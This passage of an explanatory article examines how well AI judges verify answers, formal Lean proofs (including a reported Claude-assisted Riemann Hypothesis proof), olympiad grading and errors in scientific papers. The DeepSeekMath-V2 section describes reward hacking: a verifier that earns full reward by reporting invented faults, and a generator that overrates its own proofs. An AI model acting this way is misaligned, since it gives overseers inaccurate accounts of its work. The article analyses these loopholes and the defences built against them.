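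The two findings are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared a little reasoning with somewhat more, and the first few steps may bring most of the benefit. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. Thinking about the band Oasis may help a model recall where they first played, but there is little it could think about that would help it recall a lottery number.

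The Wikipedia test also gives direct evidence of recognition without recall. Models are often worse at recalling a fact when the question reverses the order in which the source gave it. GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question kept the original order, and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them. But reasoning reduced GPT-5's nine-point difference in recall to two points, so part of a judge's advantage may disappear once the generator reasons before answering.

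### Why other studies found no gap

Song and colleagues found that having models judge their own answers improved no model's trivia score by even one point. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts had appeared often enough in training to close the gap between recalling and recognising them. That can't be true of all the questions, since the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of them correctly. It could still explain the result if the models had learned most facts either well or not at all.

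The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Questions | Candidates | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Trivia | The model's own answers | Improvement from favouring the answers it scored highly | Less than one point |
| Lu and colleagues | General knowledge and science | Answers by the same or other models | Verifier gain | Smaller gains than in most mathematics and logic |
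| Davidson and colleagues | Invented facts and past events | True answers and supplied false ones | Accuracy of verdicts compared with recall | A gap at intermediate exposure |
| Calderon and colleagues | Wikipedia facts | The true answer among three plausible false ones | Multiple choice compared with recall | Reversal harms recall but not recognition |

Song's measure can show an improvement only if the model produces the right answer at least once. Suppose a model writes 128 answers to a question about the cure for a disease, and none of them is the correct one, Hoibalbali. The model might still recognise Hoibalbali as the cure if it saw it, but it has no correct answer to favour, so the measured gap is zero. Song's result therefore applies best to a model judging its own answers, while a judge that receives claims from human authors or another model is closer to what Davidson and colleagues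 tested.

A ranking test can also find knowledge that a yes/no verdict misses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. If a model gives the current value of a constant a 90% chance of being right and the superseded value 70%, it ranks them correctly. But if it accepts anything above 50%, it will accept both. An AI judge usually sees one claim at a time, so it can accept false claims even if it would rank them below the true ones.

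### Recall and recognition on science questions

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on 126 questions from GPQA Diamond, with and without multiple-choice options. When models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. The questions require reasoning as well as memory, so they don't test recall alone.

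The fall overstates how much more the models could recognise. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed among four options for the rest would score 70% on multiple choice. The options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPQA's designers, however, had taken steps to prevent such shortcuts.

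Multiple-choice options can also lead a model to the right answer after a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that calculated a wrong value and then picked the nearest option, sometimes while stating that their own value was not listed. In *SciPredict* (2026), where models predict the results of experiments, accuracy also fell when the researchers rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones.

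Multiple choice is easier than judging a single claim because one of the options is certain to be right. A judge that could verify any claim could answer a multiple-choice question by checking each option, but a judge that can pick the best of four options may not be able to tell whether a single claim is true.

Chandak and colleagues also tested that harder task by having models judge free-form answers to questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro without an answer key, so the judges had to rely on what they knew or could work out. In more than 80% of their errors, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini accepted a wrong answer. When the prompt included the correct answer, the judge only had to compare the two answers, and even the smaller Qwen3 4B agreed with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

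### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models may be better at producing expert-like work than at understanding it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at generating a response but worse at choosing the correct one from a list. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

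The paradox compares models with people, so it does not show that a model generates better than it verifies. Suppose people score 85% at generating and 95% at choosing, while a model scores 90% and 92%. The model beats people at generating and does worse than them at choosing, as the paradox describes, but it is still better at choosing than at generating. In the paper's image experiments, models were less accurate at generating than at choosing, although people chose more accurately than the models did.

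Davidson and colleagues reply that these tasks differ in kind from recalling facts and may depend on different mechanisms. They do not explain why the two kinds of gap point in opposite directions. The models that West and colleagues tested are also old now.

Two of their results are harder to dismiss because they concern how well a model can check text, not how it compares with people. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about the story, it said they had sketched only one design. When choosing a summary of a news article, it was right every time if the alternatives were plainly wrong, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. The article was in its prompt, so a lack of stored facts does not explain the failure.

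## How large is the gap for mathematical proofs?

A proof contains almost everything a reader needs to check it, so a judge's ability to follow an argument matters more than its memory for facts. The gap is about as large as it can be for formal proofs, which a program can check, provided the theorem is stated correctly. It is smaller and much harder to measure for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

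### What Lean checks

Lean has two layers, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. The larger, the elaborator, translates what a person or a model has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. The smaller, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. A bug in the elaborator may cause a valid proof to fail, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. People who rely on Lean therefore need to trust only a small part of it.

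The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement in the file. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, it can't establish that this statement is the famous problem the author had in mind. Suppose an author wants to show that a quantity a is never smaller than b, and writes this as a − b ≥ 0. If a and b are natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The formal statement is then true for every a and b, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it even if b is larger.

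A hard conjecture also becomes easy to prove if its formal version includes a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a valid theorem because there are no such primes.

Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean proof. They can write *sorry* in place of an unfinished proof, or declare an axiom, which is a statement Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declared a conjecture as an axiom could then "prove" it in one line.

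A program called Comparator guards against most of these tricks. The Lean documentation describes two files. The reader writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has *sorry* where the proof should be. The person who claims the theorem supplies a solution file, which repeats the statement and adds a real proof. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file and uses only the axioms that the reader permits. The usual list has three:

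- *propext* treats two statements that imply each other as equal.
- *Quot.sound* lets mathematicians treat related objects as a single object.
- *Classical.choice* lets them pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

The result is trustworthy only if the reader controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the solution file beforehand, because compiling it could run code that alters the challenge. Comparator also can't help a reader who has written the wrong challenge.

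On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". According to Xataka, they are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Eight days later, mathematicians had to answer all four about the best-known open problem in their subject.

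### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of primes, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude.

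Alpöge released a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and a four-page note, but no paper. In the note he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Because he couldn't vouch for the argument himself, the case is an unusually pure test of verification.

The statement was the easiest part to settle. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics in Lean, already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge didn't write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before. It states that, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition on n excludes the negative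 even numbers. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

A mathematician can check that line in a minute, but it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which relies on other definitions. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that people have used them. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A badly wrong definition would probably have obstructed that proof.

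Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the results and running times, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) lists what was still unfinished on 22 November:

| Check | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | To find files that are not valid Lean | All 175,187 files compiled |
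| Comparison | To confirm that the library proves the intended statements | All five target theorems matched |
| Axioms | To find hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| nanoda | To check the proof with a separate kernel | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | To check it with another separate kernel | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean | To check every file with a third | All files accepted |
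| Lean's standard kernel | To recheck the complete exported proof | Still running |

Five files at first failed in lean4lean because they reached a limit on the number of steps, but they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A kernel can therefore reject a correct proof, but the reason is usually visible and easy to fix. Sutherland also tested whether the formal statement has the right meaning by checking whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

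On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying both the theorem's statement and its proof. Mint (2026) reports that they had "full confidence" in it. Their checkers worked on an inert export, a file that holds only the logical steps, so any malicious code in the original files could not run. Hindustan Times had expected this kind of review to take weeks.

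### Could every checker be wrong?

Lean has had bugs, including some in its kernel. Programmers have therefore written separate kernels in other languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean's public test site for kernels lists versions in C++, Rust, Haskell and TeX, a typesetting language. A disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug that neither would have shown alone (Lean, 2026).

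Checking a proof with several programs is much better than relying on several AI judges, which often learn the same mistakes from the same texts. But the programs' kernels all implement the same logic, so a contradiction in that logic could mislead every one of them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* omits this possibility when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once.

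The joint statement addressed this concern. According to Mint, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs must rest on assumptions of their own, since Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But mathematicians already accept comparable assumptions in their everyday work. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was about zero, and the published checks give no reason to disagree.

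The kernel's false acceptance rate is very close to zero. The accepted proofs are all correct, so the verifier gain is 1 − p, the highest possible value, where p is the share of the generator's proofs that are correct. A generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is still useful, because the kernel rejects the other 999. For the same generator, an AI judge that accepted even 2% of the incorrect proofs would accept more incorrect proofs than correct ones.

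Checking the proof also took far less time than producing it. Alpöge dates the main work from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, while nanoda checked the proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Compiling the files took about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

This comparison used to be misleading, because formal checking required someone to write a formal proof first. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then began a project to write it formally, which took from January 2003 to August 2014. For Alpöge's proof, the model also wrote the formal version.

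In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". This is close to Jason Wei's verifier's law. Understanding AI also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. On either view, the result is poor evidence about AI judges, because it shows how far a generator can get with a nearly perfect verifier, and most scientific claims have no such verifier.

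### A proof that nobody has read

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told BBC News that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. He said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that as of December no journal had published a complete account that people can read.

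Bridson also called the announcement historic, so the delay doesn't imply that he doubts the proof. Mathematicians have usually accepted a proof once specialists have followed the argument and can use its ideas elsewhere. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands it.

The length of the original library made the proof look harder to check than it was. Volunteers who analysed the library found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the mathematical tools it used. Deleting unused code shortened the library by about 8% at most, and their trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two rewritten versions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanations for readers and one of about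 76,000. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the new versions in an hour or two. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shorter version on 26 November and found no errors.

A reliable verifier also makes it easier to revise a proof. Sernau's team could replace whole parts of the argument, including one that had relied on work related to Vandiver's conjecture, and use the kernel to check whether the result still held. With only a human referee or an AI judge, every such change would have put the proof back in doubt.

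Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes Rubinstein's 265-page explanation of the proof, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. Several of its intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow. Lean has certified the code but not these pages. Its kernel won't detect a step that the explanation misdescribes, so someone has to read the prose and judge it.

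### How well models grade proofs written in prose

Another proof of the Riemann Hypothesis became public within hours of Alpöge's. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote it without AI, as a draft of more than 900 pages. The Lean library received its certificate in a day, but mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft when Understanding AI published its article the following week. The comparison is a little unfair because Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready, but even a finished manuscript of that length would take specialists months to check.

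Developers would like AI judges to do this reading. Competition problems can be used to test the judges, with experts' marks as the ground truth. IMO-GradingBench, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, contains 1,000 solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each marked by an expert. The judge sees the problem and the solution, but no model answer or marking scheme, and classifies the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect.

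OpenAI's o3, the most accurate judge in the original tests, agreed with the expert on a little over half of the solutions. Choosing among the four classes at random would give 25% agreement. When o3 had to solve problems itself, it earned less than a quarter of the marks on the harder olympiad problems from the same project. It therefore seems to have been better at marking than at solving, but the two figures are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap.

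Agreement over four classes is also a poor measure of false acceptances. Suppose one judge accepts 100 almost-correct solutions and another accepts 100 worthless ones. Both make 100 mistakes, but a mathematician could tolerate the first judge's far more easily. The models have improved a lot since these tests, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two abilities than for estimating how well current judges perform.

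The same researchers built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Each model's average mark from the grader, taken over all the problems it attempted, correlated above 0.9 with its average mark from the experts. This is good enough to rank models, but it is weaker evidence that the grader can decide whether a particular proof is correct, because marks that are too high on one proof and too low on another cancel out in an average. The grader also had a reference solution to work from, which doesn't exist for an open problem.

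### Training a verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

Developers can also train a model to check proofs instead of prompting a general one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Rewarding a model for correct final answers had worked well in competitions that ask for a number, but a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a theorem has no final number to compare.

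The developers began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to mark a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap 0. The verifier had to write a report on the faults in a proof and then give its own mark. If the expert's mark was s and the verifier's was v, its reward for the mark was:

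score reward = 1 − |v − s|

A verifier can earn the full reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses this but reports a nonexistent mistake in the final line still earns the full reward if it also gives the proof 0, even though its report would lead the author to fix the wrong line.

To close the loophole, the developers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's reports. It reads the problem, the proof and the report, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. The developers then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a report with invented faults received little or no reward even when its mark was right. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed just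 as accurate.

Part of that rise could come from the verifier learning to get higher scores from the meta-verifier without becoming more accurate, since the same kind of model both rewarded the verifier and measured its improvement. The design still makes sense because a specific objection is usually easier to check than a whole proof.

Next came the generator. The developers had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore made the generator write a proof followed by a review of it, and rewarded both:

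reward = 0.76 × (the verifier's mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (the reward for the review)

The reward for the review is the score reward, with the generator's own mark compared with the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the review. The whole sum counts only if the output has the required format. If the meta-verifier gives an accurate review full marks, the possible rewards for completely correct and completely wrong proofs are:

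| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, the generator can get a higher reward by admitting failure. Let q be the probability that the verifier will score its proof 1 rather than 0. The expected reward is q for claiming that the proof is correct and 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q) for admitting that it is wrong, so the claim has the higher expected reward only if q is above one half. The reward is highest when the generator finds and repairs the fault, so it also learns to revise its proof before finishing.

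As the generator improved, faults in its proofs became harder to find. The verifier needed new marked examples, but experts would have been slow to mark them, so the developers replaced most of the expert marking with repeated verification. The verifier checked each new proof several times, writing an independent report each time. The meta-verifier then assessed each report that claimed a fault several times, and the objection counted only if most assessments confirmed it. A proof received the lowest mark given in any report if enough confirmed reports supported that mark. If no objection was confirmed, the proof received 1. The developers left out unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced expert marking entirely.

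A made-up example shows why both models are necessary. Suppose the verifier flags a real fault in 30% of its readings of a faulty proof and a nonexistent one in 10% of its readings of a sound proof. With eight independent readings, it will flag the real fault at least once 94% of the time, but it will also flag at least one nonexistent fault in 57% of sound proofs. Now suppose the meta-verifier confirms 90% of the real objections and 10% of the false ones, and a single confirmed objection is enough to mark a proof down. The procedure still catches about 92% of the faulty proofs, but wrongly marks down only about 8% of the sound ones.

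The calculation holds only if the readings are independent. If the verifier lacks the knowledge to see a fault, all eight readings will miss it, and the proof will enter the training data with a mark of 1. The next verifier then learns to accept proofs like it.

Using a large amount of computation, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. Experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the system wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the most promising. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work.

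The result is stronger evidence for self-verification than the attempts that relied on prompting alone, since one model both wrote and checked the proofs. The model needed expert marks and a good deal of training to do this. The evidence also comes from at most a few dozen contest problems, all with short proofs that use familiar methods. A proof of a new theorem may be a hundred times longer and use results that only a few specialists know.

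### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In early October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, many of them produced by a model it had not released. Understanding AI counts 706 results, perhaps because it counted slightly differently. The release included claims related to two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, the Riemann Hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

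OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results by the time of publication. The company later withdrew three manuscripts because of an elementary error and corrected several others whose faults had invalidated their claimed results, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which draws on an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee.

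Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, or about 0.4%. That rate counts only errors that somebody has found and OpenAI has acknowledged, so it can't be used to estimate the share of manuscripts that are wrong. Many of them may have had no careful reader. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee.

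Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to judge one of the most striking results. Its response called the manuscript a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit without a full expert audit. That verdict may have been based on a real error or on how implausibly ambitious the claim was. In early November, it would also have been reasonable for a general model to rate a short proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as unlikely to be correct. A verdict like this becomes useful once it identifies a faulty step that a mathematician can check.

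The 300 formalised results are better supported, but their formal statements may still not match the original problems. For the Riemann Hypothesis, other people had written the formal statement long before the proof existed. For a more obscure problem, someone has to write a new one, and if a model does this, a person or another model must judge whether it matches the original. Researchers have already found faults in automatically produced formal proofs, including some connected with the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. OpenAI claimed in September to have solved a special case of that problem.

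Even a low rate of mistakes in the statements can affect a large share of the accepted proofs, because a model is more likely to prove an easier statement. Suppose a model formalises 1,000 open problems and accidentally makes 50 of them much easier. If it can prove 5% of the faithful versions and 80% of the easy ones, the kernel will accept about 48 proofs of the intended theorems and 40 proofs of the easier statements, all of them valid. The 5% of statements that were wrong would then account for nearly half of the accepted proofs.

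A mathematician can reduce this risk by reading only the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. This keeps most of the advantage of formal checking, but a specialist must still read each statement, and 372 problems from many fields require many specialists.

New claims are arriving faster than anyone can check them. On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI announced solutions to a 47-year-old problem from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, about whether there are computations that nobody can speed up. Anthropic acknowledged that no mathematician had checked its proof. Google published a method for splitting large numbers into prime factors, also without an independent check. According to a count by the website MLQ.ai, cited in Леви's column *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* in the newspaper Kommersant, the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 claimed proofs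 by 30 November. The other claims may well be right, but until someone supplies a formal proof or reads the prose one, outsiders have little evidence beyond the developers' word.

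## How well do AI judges find errors in scientific papers and in claims about them?

Most research papers have no formal version that a program could check, so an AI judge has to read the papers themselves. A paper may contain dozens of pages of argument, equations and figures, and the judge isn't told where to look. Researchers measure the judge's success by recall, the share of real errors it finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

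### SPOT: 91 errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contain 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. The researchers started from a collection of withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, and only papers from 2024 onwards, so that the models were unlikely to have learned about the errors in training. Human annotators then checked that a reader could find each error from the archived copy alone.

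Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. A report counted as correct if it gave the right place and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error. The table gives averages over eight runs for five of the ten models:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Errors found at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
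| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

These figures imply that o3 reported about four errors per paper, with about 15 wrong reports for each correct one. The models rarely found the same error repeatedly across the eight runs. Running o3 four times nearly doubled the share of errors it found, but would also produce up to four times as many reports to check.

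Results also depended on the kind of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a much weaker judge of proofs, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

Son and colleagues counted every reported error that was not on their list as wrong, even though a paper can contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. To see how much this mattered, they had experts examine the reports on two papers. In a mathematics paper withdrawn because of a gap in its central argument, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both criticised only the one section that the gap did not affect. In a materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other after. Gemini pointed out a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres, which made it 10,000 times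 too small. That mistake was probably real, so the models' true precision may be a little higher than the table suggests, though two papers are too few to tell how much.

### A newer model on SPOT's proofs

Those models date from spring 2025. A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 26 of the SPOT papers, which contain 29 errors in mathematical or computer science proofs and equations. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single run. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs the same model many times, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

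PAT first divides a paper by theme and assigns more computation to the harder parts. Separate agents then review each part with the whole paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. In one paper, the single reading missed a false claim about maps between operator spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

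Jayaram and colleagues print these results beside o3's 21.1%, but they warn that the numbers are not directly comparable because their grader was more lenient about wording. The 21.1% also covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. A fairer baseline is the 62.6% of equation and proof errors that o3 found in four runs. The newer systems are better, but the improvement is much smaller than a rise from 21% to 90%.

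PAT can also search the web, where notices about these papers' errors are public, and the researchers describe no safeguard against its finding them. More importantly, they don't report PAT's precision. They note that if a judge lists ten issues per reading and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, a person would have to check about 100 issues to find it. They designed PAT to avoid this problem, but the test doesn't show how well they succeeded, because every paper in it had an error and they counted only the errors found.

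### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran an AI checker on papers that had not been chosen for having errors. The checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that contradicts a table, and then to discard false reports. It costs less than $0.50 per paper.

The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. For NeurIPS, the average rose from 3.8 reported mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase.

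Some of the checker's reports are wrong. To estimate precision, the researchers reviewed all 316 reports on 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Several of the false reports came from errors in converting the PDF to text. For example, a lost square root turned a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n. The researchers chose the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported a substantive mistake, so precision could be lower in the rest.

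Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in a real paper. The researchers therefore planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. In an earlier test described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found the planted error in 7 of 13 papers. Planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, which the authors and reviewers have already missed.

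If both rates held for an average NeurIPS paper of 2025, about five of the 5.9 errors reported in it would be real, and the paper would contain about eight real errors in total. Most would be minor, but some errors were serious. In one paper on optimal control, a single error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

### What authors said about PAT

Authors are well placed to confirm a mistake once someone has pointed it out. Google offered PAT to people preparing submissions to ICML, another machine-learning conference, and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. The tool, then based on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed the authors:

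| Response | ICML (733 authors) | STOC (124 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| PAT found a substantive gap in the theory | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Ran new experiments as a result | 31% | Not asked |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| Would use PAT again | 92.1% | 97% |

The first question asked about significant errors that took more than an hour to fix, so the ICML result is impressive. However, fewer than one reply came in for every five submissions, and authors whom PAT had helped may have been more willing to answer. Over a third of the ICML respondents did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all wanted to use it again. This makes sense for someone who knows the paper well and can dismiss a false report in a minute. An outside reader would find the false reports much harder to dismiss.

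### Rerunning the experiments

An AI agent can check a paper by downloading its code and data and trying to obtain the same results. In July 2026, SAI, a company that reviews research, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of them had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) gives the same two counts but out of 105 completed reproductions, which makes the shares slightly lower.

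Running a paper's code can expose problems that the manuscript doesn't show. One paper mainly promoted its method for training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. A judge with only the manuscript would have had no reason to doubt the lower figure. AI-written papers may need this kind of check even more. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports integrity defects in 114 of 135 such papers and notes the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

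A failed reproduction is much weaker evidence against a paper. Missing files and broken software caused many of SAI's failures, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available. The agent may also be at fault. *RECLAIM* (2026) gives agents a similar task, recovering one central result from each of 100 papers, but uses it to test the agents, so it would count against the agent a failure that SAI's audit would count against the paper.

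Independent attempts can help separate the two explanations. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so some of the agents must have been mistaken or have tested different things.

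Reruns are also expensive. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of SAI's papers at about $8,900, many thousands of times what it costs to have Bianchi and colleagues' checker read it.

### Why finding errors does not certify a paper

Suppose a paper contains five mistakes, and a checker has an independent 60% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one 99% of the time, so the author will nearly always learn something useful. But it will find all five only 8% of the time. If the author fixes what it found and runs the checker again, a clean report may mean only that this checker can't detect the remaining mistakes.

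What a clean report on a single paper is worth can be worked out in the same way as verifier gain, with papers in place of answers. Take 1,000 invented papers, of which 30% have a serious error. Suppose the judge flags 60% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate):

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 140 | 560 | 700 |
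| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The flags are worth following up, since 56% of the flagged papers have a serious error, compared with 30% of all papers. But the judge cleared 120 of the 300 flawed papers, a false acceptance rate of 40%. Those 120 make up 18% of the 680 papers it cleared.

If the judge flagged 90% of the flawed papers instead of 60%, only 5% of the papers it cleared would be flawed. But if its false-alarm rate also rose to 60% because it flagged papers more readily, that share would be 10%, and it would flag 420 sound papers. A result like PAT's 89.7% is only a rough guide to how many flawed papers a judge would flag. Using a clean report to certify that a paper is sound also requires knowing the false-alarm rate and the share of all papers that are flawed. SPOT can't provide either because all its papers are flawed.

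Widespread use of such tools could make certification harder. Jayaram and colleagues warn that weak papers may look stronger if their authors use AI to remove the obvious problems, and human reviewers would then have to work harder to tell them from good papers.

### Claims that misrepresent a study

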